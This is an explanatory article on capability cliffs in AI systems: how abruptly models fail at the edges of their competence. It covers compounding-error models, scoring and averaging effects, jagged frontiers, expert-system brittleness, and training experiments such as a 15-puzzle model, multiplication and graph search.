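# Capability cliffs: how abruptly AI systems fail at the edges of their competence

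## What a capability cliff is, and how it differs from gradual decline

A capability cliff is a large drop in an AI system's success rate over a narrow range of difficulty or unfamiliarity. The system succeeds at almost every task up to some point and at very few just past it. The opposite pattern is graceful degradation, in which success declines slowly enough that early errors are a sign of later ones. The difference matters to anyone who trusts a system because of its past results, since a good record on tasks short of a cliff gives few signs of the failures beyond it. Engineers have argued about abrupt failure in AI since the 1980s, and much of the current debate is about large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it.

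For example, in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a very small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, the game of sliding fifteen numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid. The training data were a million random starting boards, each with a full solution from a conventional algorithm, all written as strings of symbols. The model learned to predict the next symbol, and therefore the next move. It then solved 2,998 of 3,000 boards that it had not seen in training. Memorization cannot explain the score, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the training set held about one in ten million of them.

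Bhatia next gave the model a board one move away from its solution. The model made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already in order. The cause was the training data. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the easy boards were out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the model had learned from. In Bhatia's plot, accuracy is near perfect on well-scrambled boards and drops steeply as the boards get easier. This is a toy model trained on a single puzzle, so the result does not show how often commercial systems behave like this. But it does show that a model with a near-perfect test score can still fail abruptly, and that it can do so on easy problems, where a person would be least likely to look for failures.

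### A scale and a steep fall

A capability cliff is a large drop in an AI system's success rate over a small part of an ordered range of tasks. The term has a definite meaning only if the tasks are ordered, whether by difficulty, length or distance from familiar data. A fall from 0.95 to 0.10 between two neighbouring positions in that order is a cliff, while the same fall spread evenly across the whole range is gradual decline.

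Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for what counts as a cliff, and they use the word for quite different findings. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduced a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks, reports a "difficulty cliff" between easy and hard settings. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 71.9% on code and 33.1% on geometry, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 61.8% and 11.8%. These falls are large, but results from only two settings can't show whether performance dropped suddenly or declined steadily between them. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) defines a "cliff point" as the last peak after which performance declines without recovery. This definition marks where a decline begins but doesn't specify how steep it must be. The method also discards scores of exactly zero as invalid outputs, which could remove the lowest scores from a genuine collapse.

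*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) uses the term more strictly. It tests reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, on graph problems of increasing complexity. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly. The drop remained when the graph was a simple chain that required no searching or backtracking.

The way results are plotted or summarized can make a cliff appear or disappear. *ATLAS* (2026) measured 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Up to 128,000 tokens, most models declined in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis, meaning that each doubling of length lowered success by about the same amount. The first doubling adds 8,000 tokens and the last adds 64,000, so each extra token lowers success about eight times as much in the first doubling as in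 the last. On an ordinary axis, the same line would look like a steep drop that levels off. Beyond 128,000 tokens, the models' results diverged sharply, and some of the curves show cliffs that disappear in a summary comparing only two ranges of length.

The shape of a curve can also be evidence about why a system fails. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) compares two explanations of failure in language agents, which are models that carry out long tasks one action at a time. In the first, errors accumulate. The model has some probability of getting each step right, called the step accuracy, and success should decline smoothly as the task grows harder. In the second, the agent can keep track of only so much about its situation, so success should stay high at first, drop over a narrow range of difficulty, and then remain low.

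### Jagged frontiers and random errors

Many surprising failures don't fall along a scale of increasing difficulty. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to have a car cleaned. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Six of the seven preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Across this errand and two similar ones, to a petrol station and a tyre shop, those six models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly.

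The comparison case was a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense. People find the two questions about equally easy, and the car wash is no further along any scale than the coffee shop. This is a jagged frontier, an uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do, where tasks that look equally hard to people fall on different sides. The term describes where the boundary runs, but not how fast success changes across it, which can be abrupt or gradual.

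The experimenters did vary one quantity, the distance, and the models' preference for walking followed much the same S-shaped curve for the car wash as for the coffee shop. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving. The models seem to have based their answers on how far the trip was and largely ignored its purpose. If so, a model that recommends driving to a car wash five kilometres away is right by luck, and it would get full marks on a test containing only distant car washes.

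Random error is another kind of failure, in which the model answers the same question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the bare car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times and got no correct answer. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on each try would fail all twenty only about once in ninety such runs, so the failure was close to systematic. When the prompt required the model to set out the situation, task, action and result, it answered correctly 85% of the time. Jo worked alone and tested one model on one question, but the result shows that a model can fail repeatedly on a question it has the knowledge to answer.

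Two measures help to tell these patterns apart. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each task on any given try, and its tries are independent. Then pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while pass^4 is 0.9⁴, about 66%. If the model instead always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the other 10%, both measures are 90%. Average accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a user needs the gap between the two measures to tell which kind of unreliability they face.

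*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. A perturbation is a controlled change to a question that tests whether the answer stays right. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and scored 100% on the family version of pass@4. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across both repeated tries and variants. Most of these models' remaining errors therefore come from inconsistency on things they can do. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one model in a panel of five had already got wrong, so the percentages do not describe easy questions in general.

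### Steepness and visibility

A capability cliff causes trouble when a system's output on tasks beyond its ability looks like its output on tasks it can do. A pocket calculator has a cliff, but it rarely harms anyone because the calculator displays an error when a number is too long. Users can also see the limit when a language model refuses a task it can't do.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that have this quality. Asked about a car wash 50 metres away, one model called driving inefficient, listed reasons and offered to help organise the rest of the day. The other said the question was trickier than it sounded, then recommended walking. A reader who did not already know the answer would see no reason in the tone of either reply to check it.

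Bhatia's puzzle model is an intermediate case. Any program that checks the rules would catch its illegal move, but only after the model had made it. The model's confidence gave no advance warning, since it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. On these boards it had almost no calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of success. Where neither the output nor the confidence reveals a failure, testers can resort to adversarial search, a deliberate hunt for inputs on which a system fails. Users without such a search may accept wrong output (over-reliance) or reject correct output after seeing one absurd answer (under-reliance).

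Early errors in a gradual decline serve as a warning only if somebody recognises them as errors. If a system gets slowly worse but still writes fluently, a user who cannot judge the subject may get no more warning than they would before a cliff.

### Brittleness in the expert systems of the 1980s

The older word for this kind of failure is brittleness, the tendency to fail when conditions differ slightly from those a system's builders planned for. The term entered AI with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. The pioneers of these systems did not consistently write that they failed suddenly, though later accounts often credit them with that claim.

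In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) used "brittleness" for software that fails on problems its builders did not foresee. They quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written in 1983 that expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually do not recognize their own limitations". Neither description includes a sudden drop in performance. Lenat and colleagues illustrated the problem with a medical rule that if the doctor asks whether the patient has a symptom and the patient answers yes, the program should conclude that the patient has it. The rule works in many cases but fails when the patient misunderstands the question, misremembers or lies. A program that treats "patient" as a label with no meaning has no way to detect these errors.

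Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, drew on experience with systems in use, and their account looks more like slow repair than collapse. Their main example was R1, which worked out complete configurations for customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules and made so many mistakes that the project was nearly cancelled three times. Staff traced the reported errors to faulty or missing knowledge and fixed them. The system grew to some 3,500 rules and eventually configured over 97% of orders for one family of machines. Bobrow and colleagues also warned that explicit representations of knowledge often leave out the limits of that knowledge, and advised builders to avoid tasks that rely mainly on common sense, which they called a "tar pit".

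The image of a cliff comes from Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987). *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* describes expert systems as operating on a high plateau until they reach the edge of their knowledge, when "they fall off precipitously to levels of ultimate incompetence". People fall too, but from a broader plateau and more gently, because they can fall back on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can try general electronics, then the handbook, and finally shaking the device.

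Lenat and Feigenbaum supported the image with examples rather than a measured performance curve. They suggested that a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots, and that a factory scheduler might be unable to work out that a milling machine with a hole in its base plate can still handle large parts. Both examples change the kind of problem rather than making one kind gradually harder, so the claim of a precipitous fall, though plausible, rested on experience and intuition.

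They proposed broad knowledge as the cure. Their Breadth Hypothesis was that intelligent performance in unexpected situations often requires falling back on general knowledge or drawing analogies with distant fields. They estimated that under a million structured entries would bring a significant improvement, and that the work would take about two centuries of human labour, $50 million and a decade. The project, Cyc, would begin with some 400 encyclopedia articles. Staff would encode each by hand, along with the common sense its writer had taken for granted, and then cover about 30,000 more by copying and editing. An essay hosted at neonvagabond.xyz, a weak source, reports that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks and that its spin-offs closed without notable success. Language models have since gained a kind of breadth from text. The car-wash question calls for the kind of everyday knowledge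 that Cyc's builders had in mind, so this breadth has not eliminated the problem, though it may well have made such failures rarer.

Outside AI, engineers gave brittleness the stricter meaning. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defined it as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries. In a later lecture, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods traced warnings about brittleness in autonomous systems back to 1987 and cited the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example of brittle collapse.

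*Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) draws on materials science to define brittleness as H / D, where H is performance within the conditions a system tolerates and D is performance outside them, each measured as an area under a curve. If performance collapses at the boundary, D is small and brittleness is high. The paper also weights each area by how often conditions fall inside or outside the tolerated range, so an abrupt failure matters little if conditions rarely leave that range.

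### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily reach adult level in checkers or intelligence tests than match a one-year-old in perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over a very long time, and that people underrate these skills because they feel effortless. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, offers a rough rule for which tasks will be hard for machines.

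The newer terms describe uneven ability without giving a rule for which tasks AI will find hard. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 experiment on management consultants using AI, and in 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised "jagged intelligence" for models that solve very hard problems but fail at trivial ones. Kelly and colleagues credit both with the idea of the jagged frontier, but their own results suggest that Moravec's rule still partly holds. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on their easy questions, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text.

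## Why success can fall steeply: compounding errors, scoring rules and averages

Success can fall steeply without a special cause. A system that makes rare, unrelated mistakes will still fail almost every task once the tasks are long enough, and strict scoring or testing only a few task lengths can make that decline look sudden. Averaging, in contrast, can turn many sudden falls into one gentle slope. Researchers need to account for these effects before treating a success curve as evidence of how a system fails.

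### Rare errors on a long task

Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If p is the same for every step and mistakes are independent, the system completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives the length H at which this probability has fallen to s, which is H = ln s / ln p.

With a step accuracy of 0.99, success falls to 50% at about 69 steps. With 0.999, it does so at about 693. When errors are rare, a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, because ln p is very close to −(1 − p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the formula. Improving step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the length of task that a model can finish, even though the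 gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

Radioactive decay follows the same curve, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested describing AI agents by a half-life, the task length at which they succeed half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Doubling the task length squares the probability of success. Whatever the value of p, an agent's success rate is 0.5^0.1, or 93%, on tasks a tenth as long as its half-life, and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, on tasks ten times as long. A user who needs 99% reliability can rely on such a system only for tasks about a seventieth as long as the ones it completes half the time.

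A smooth curve can look like a cliff when it is measured at only two lengths. The system with a step accuracy of 0.99 succeeds on 93% of 7-step tasks and 0.1% of 690-step tasks, which looks like competence followed by collapse. But between those lengths, each extra step lowers the success rate by the same 1% of its current value. A logarithmic length axis adds to the impression of a cliff because it stretches the short lengths into a long plateau with an apparent edge. On a linear axis, the curve falls fastest at the start and then flattens out.

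This decline can also be predicted from short tasks. Seven failures in a hundred are enough to estimate the step accuracy and to predict that roughly half of all 70-step tasks will fail. By the definitions used here, this is graceful degradation, however bad the results on long tasks are.

The model is most useful as a baseline for judging measured curves. Under pⁿ, the gap between the task lengths at which success is 80% and 20% is exactly twice the length at which it is 50%. For p = 0.99, the two lengths are about 22 and 160 steps, a gap of 138. If a measured curve falls from 80% to 20% over a much shorter gap, something other than the steady accumulation of errors must be contributing; otherwise, steady accumulation is enough to explain the fall.

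Real agents can also fix their mistakes, which makes the decline gentler. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. At each step, an agent on the right track has a 3% chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal. If the agent never corrects errors, it avoids fatal failure for 100 steps about 10% of the time. If it makes new errors at the same rate but has a 25% chance at each step of noticing and repairing an error, that rises to about 60%.

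### Does step accuracy stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that accuracy stays constant from step to step, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and give the new total without writing out any working. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

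Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model did much better than that at the start. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on. The models could easily look up numbers or add them in isolation, but had trouble doing both while keeping a running total.

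Accuracy might have fallen because the model's input was getting longer, because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these causes, the experimenters rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone did some damage, though less in larger models. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in the history. Because the experimenters chose the errors themselves, the results support a causal claim, which a correlation between early and late errors would not.

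Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they also got worse as errors were added to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy remained stable at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so it is unclear whether the training or the cleaner history made the difference. Prompting ordinary Gemma3 models to work step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to check their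 previous totals gave mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but that works only on tasks that don't depend on older turns.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. At a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the pⁿ model, those lengths correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps, one in 1,900 and one in 540. All three step accuracies are above 99.8%, yet the longest run is 18 times the shortest. These are 2025 models, and the absolute numbers will have changed since.

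Under strict scoring, self-conditioning (the tendency to err more often after a mistake) cannot make success fall faster than pⁿ. If one mistake ruins the task, later ones cannot make the result any worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate in written reasoning of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. For this reason, its limit on success uses only the error rates that follow a correct history. A strict success curve becomes steeper than pⁿ only if steps get less reliable even when every earlier step was correct. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that allow repairs or give partial credit, because it makes an agent least reliable when it has something to repair.

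It is less certain how much of this applies to practical work. Sinha and colleagues judged from written annotations of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. That drop could occur because some files are harder to edit, even if one error doesn't make the next more likely.

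### Falls steeper than the yardstick

Some measured curves fall faster than pⁿ. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of that year on three repetitive tasks of varying length. The tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of a small alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models had no calculators or other tools, and an answer counted only if all of it was correct.

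The constant-error model, pⁿ, did not fit any of the 19 combinations of AI model and task. Success stayed high on short strings and then dropped around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 positions across the combinations. It fell from 80% to 20% over a span of 0.61 to 1.55 times the length at which success was 50%. Under pⁿ, that span would be exactly 2 times the 50% length, so the observed falls were clearly steeper, though even the narrowest covered more than half of the 50% length.

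Hou and colleagues describe the curves with the formula exp(−βNα^(N−1)), where N is the length, β is the error rate at the start and α is the factor by which each added position raises the error rate. If α is 1, the error rate is constant. If α is 1.05, the error rate per position on a 50-position task is about eleven times the rate on a single position. Three other formulas with a bend in them fitted about as well, so the data show that errors accelerate but not why. The result is complicated by the fact that each prompt contained ten problems, so longer strings also meant much more surrounding text.

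The experimenters then split the quantum task into parts, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% length from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. With a constant error rate per step, splitting should make no difference, because two halves both succeed with probability p^(n/2) × p^(n/2) = pⁿ, the same as the whole task. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it made mistakes when joining the parts.

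An error rate can also rise because later steps are harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separated three tasks that a model had to do throughout a long run: notice whether a record had appeared before, process the current record, and keep a count. Errors in spotting duplicates rose with length, while processing stayed about stable and the count contained no errors. A single figure for step accuracy would have hidden this difference. The rise came from records that the model had to recall from further back and from new records that it mistook for old ones. Recall at a fixed distance did not get worse.

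Other measurements fit the simple model better. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly small or older models on four synthetic tasks and found that a constant-error curve fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. The other eight followed a threshold shape, with near-perfect results up to some length and then a drop. Each curve covered only five task lengths, so the test had limited power to tell the shapes apart. Step accuracy in the longer runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, which seems to contradict a constant-error curve. The two findings are compatible if much of the drop came after the first mistake, when the run already counted as a failure under strict scoring.

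### Scoring the whole answer or its parts

The scoring rule can create a jump by itself. The best-known version of this argument concerns model size rather than task difficulty. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure.

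The arithmetic is that of pⁿ, with the length held fixed and p allowed to change. Suppose that a model gets each digit of an answer right with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Accuracy per digit | Average wrong digits out of five | Five-digit answers entirely right | Twenty-digit answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
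| 80% | 1.0 | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily down the table, while the last column stays near zero and then rises steeply. Reading the table from bottom to top shows how a model does as problems get harder. A modest drop in accuracy per digit, from 99% to 90%, cuts success on the long answers from 82% to 12%.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The share of answers that were entirely correct jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. Small test sets had also exaggerated the jump, since a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With more questions, even the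 small models scored above chance. In a large public collection of tests, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial "emergence" in image-processing networks by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cut-off.

They did not claim that real jumps never happen, and later work suggests that some do. The 2022 paper had already shown that three of its tasks jumped under measures that give partial credit. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken that evidence, because they show that two of those measures, BLEU and ROUGE, can change sharply when the underlying error rate changes only a little. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides a better test. It scored models on multiple-choice exams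 by the probability they gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure, and plotted this against how well they predicted text in training. Exam performance still began to improve only once text prediction had passed a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into two separate groups on an addition task, and the groups remained under a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that one of the criteria Schaeffer and colleagues used was so demanding that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for four successively larger models would not have counted as a jump.

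Another, practical reply is that users often need the whole answer to be right, whether or not the jumps are real. Hou and colleagues defend strict scoring on this ground, arguing that a sum with one wrong digit is simply wrong. Similarly, a payment sent to an account number with 19 of its 20 digits correct does not reach its recipient. For these users, the fall in the last column is the one that matters, and a smoother measure does not make it any less serious. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that the best measure depends on what people want from the output.

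Partial scores are still worth collecting because they can provide a warning that strict scores hide. A developer who sees accuracy per digit slip from 99% to 97% as problems get harder can expect whole-answer success on twenty digits to fall from 82% to 54%, and can see where the trend is heading. Users of the finished product don't get this warning, because they see only complete answers and may not be able to judge whether they are correct.

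### How averages hide sharp falls

A hypothetical system does ten kinds of task. It always completes the first kind at up to 10 steps and never beyond that, the second at up to 20, and so on up to 100 for the tenth. Success on each kind therefore falls from 100% to zero at a single point. Yet if a benchmark contains equal numbers of each kind, average success falls gradually from 100% to zero, dropping ten percentage points every ten steps. The average is accurate, but a person who uses the system for only one kind of task can learn almost nothing from it about where the system will fail.

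Averaging also misleads when tasks differ less sharply. Suppose that half of all tasks have a step accuracy of 0.9 and half have 0.999. Average success is 55% at 20 steps. The rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate predicts 30% at 40 steps, but the actual rate is 49%, because nearly all the difficult tasks have failed by then and the easy ones rarely fail. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that the system makes fewer errors as a task goes on.

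This problem has affected the study of real agents. Ord warned in 2025 that averaging across tasks could make failure rates appear to decline. In February 2026, he used a new analysis of success rates by the AI evaluator METR to conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that failure rates probably do decline within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that a curve of average success rates cannot support this conclusion. With a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks, failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task can all produce exactly the same average.

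Repeated runs of each task help separate these cases. Like pass^k, they show whether a system always solves the same tasks or succeeds on different ones by chance. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs in 83% of repeated sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. So a good part of the gentle slope seems to come from differences between tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, Zhao's method suggested that failure rates rise as a task goes on, but in the newer data the result depended on how the evaluators had obtained the human completion times. The result also rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued.

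Mixing tasks with different constant error rates can only make the average success rate fall more gently than pⁿ. Mixing easy and hard problems of that kind therefore cannot explain the steep curves that Hou and colleagues measured.

### The shape each explanation predicts

Plotting the logarithm of the success rate against task length, with length on a linear scale, helps to compare the explanations. A constant error rate with independent errors gives a straight line, and an error rate that rises during the task bends the line downwards. Successful repairs make the decline less steep. A mixture of tasks with different constant error rates bends the line upwards. A mixture of tasks with sharp limits can bend it either way, and the even staircase from 100% to zero bends it downwards. The table also includes the limited-capacity account from *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, in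 which an agent can keep track of only a limited amount of information.

| Explanation | Success on whole tasks as length grows | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, independent errors | Smooth decline along pⁿ | Splitting the work changes nothing |
| Errors that become more frequent with length | High at first, then steeper than pⁿ | Later steps are less reliable even after a correct history |
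| Self-conditioning | Unchanged under strict scoring; lower where repairs are possible | Replacing wrong answers in the history restores accuracy |
| Limited capacity | High, then a fall over a narrow range, then low | The fall comes at a similar load on different tasks |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Steep | Scores for single steps change smoothly |
| A mixture of tasks with different limits | Gentler than for any one kind of task | Each kind of task falls steeply; repeated runs agree |

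Several of these effects can operate at once and partly cancel out. Errors that accelerate within every task bend the curve down, but a wide enough mix of easy and hard tasks can bend it back up, and the result can be close to a straight line. A benchmark average that follows pⁿ is therefore weak evidence that success on any single task does.

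## Training experiments: does competence end where the training data ends?

A success curve shows where a system starts to fail, but not whether that point has anything to do with the data it learned from. Outsiders can't check this for commercial models because they don't know the training data. If such a model gets 12-digit multiplications wrong, they can't tell whether it was trained on ten of them or ten million. In a training experiment, researchers choose the data, so they can check whether the model starts to fail where the data ends. They can also train a second model on different data to see whether the point of failure moves.

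### A puzzle model that had never started near the end

Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle solved scrambled boards but failed on nearly finished ones. Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of each training sentence list the starting board. Each later symbol names the tile that slides into the empty square, until a full stop marks the solved board. Bhatia never gave the model the rules, and counted its most probable next symbol as its move.

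Before training, the model moved at random, and most of its moves were physically impossible. After training, it copied the algorithm that produced its training solutions, making the same moves on 2,996 of the 3,000 test boards. On two others, it reached the solution by a different route.

Nearly finished boards are so rare that the million random starting boards in the training data most likely included none. But every training solution passes through such boards in its last few moves. The model was therefore trained on boards one move from the end a million times, almost certainly always after a long list of moves. It made the right final move in 2,998 tests but could not make the same kind of move when it came first.

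Bhatia infers that the model does well where it has plenty of training data, whether or not the problems are easy, and that its pattern of failure is the opposite of human learners'. The pⁿ model, in which errors accumulate with each move, can't explain this, because the failures occur on the boards that need the fewest moves.

### Multiplication inside and outside the trained sizes

In most training experiments the unfamiliar problems are also longer, which makes it harder to tell whether models fail because of the unfamiliarity or the length. In an early test, *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, from one digit by one digit up to four digits by two. The model did well on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

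Even after training on fully worked solutions, the model was almost perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on and failed entirely on others. The team also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, hoping for grokking, a delayed shift from memorizing answers to learning a general rule. One such run made 60 passes through the data and cost $50,000, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

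Dziri and colleagues explain the results as pattern matching. When the model solved a new problem, its training data had usually contained the same pieces of calculation. This was much less common for problems it got wrong. The model's written working was also a poor guide to how it found its answers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the worked solutions, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error.

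The edge is less clear-cut in this experiment than in Bhatia's. Dziri and colleagues controlled only GPT-3's extra training, and they suspect that the model had already memorized some products from its original training text. Larger multiplications also have more steps, so accuracy would fall somewhat even if the error rate per step stayed constant. Competence can also end before the training data does. GPT-2 XL, a smaller model that the team trained from scratch on 90 million problems of up to four digits by four, still got three-digit by three-digit test problems wrong. These models are old, so their scores don't show how well current models multiply.

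More recent experiments still show abrupt failures. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that models that learned only from final answers scored at or within a few points of chance on sequences twice as long as the longest in training.

### The same network with different data

A stronger test keeps the network fixed and changes its training data. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each problem was a set of points joined by one-way links, and the model had to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal. Finding the next step in a simple logical proof is an equivalent problem. The measure of difficulty was the lookahead, roughly how many steps ahead the model must search to tell the right path from the wrong ones.

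Models with the same design reached very different limits after training on 883 million examples each. Random graphs mostly have a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly at five, even though its data included some graphs with that lookahead. Another model saw every lookahead up to 20 equally often, in graphs built to make shortcuts useless, and was almost perfect on all the test sets. A third model got the same balanced training, but only up to a lookahead of 12. It also succeeded at 13 and 14, but not beyond. Since the same design could handle 20, the limit at 14 came from the data.

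The researchers then examined how the successful models worked. For each point, a model keeps a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer of the network merges these sets, so a set can double in size at every layer. The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than their training problems needed, so training did not require them to search as far as possible.

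Even with better data, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew. Larger networks showed no clear advantage, and models that could write out intermediate steps still struggled with larger graphs.

Training on examples that are too hard can keep a model from learning a general method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell exactly whether two points are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ. The diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between points, so the limit is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. The model learns the general method from training graphs within this limit, but from larger-diameter graphs it learns a shortcut based on how many links each point has. When the team removed the graphs that were too hard, standard transformers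 learned the general method too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) cites a similar finding on language models, in which reinforcement learning improved reasoning only if the problems were not much harder than those in earlier training.

The way a model trains on its data can also move the edge:

- **Length of training.** *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that performance on longer inputs peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 training steps under the usual recipe and then got worse. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the problem.
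- **Length of examples.** Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, showed mathematically that longer training examples can be exponentially more efficient than a larger number of examples.
- **Order of examples.** LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained models on 0.3% of the possible problems in a form of arithmetic where numbers wrap around at 9,973. With the examples in the same order on every pass, two models reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen problems. With the same examples reshuffled on every pass, accuracy was 0.30%. The unseen problems were no larger than the trained ones, so this result concerns gaps within the data rather than its outer limit.

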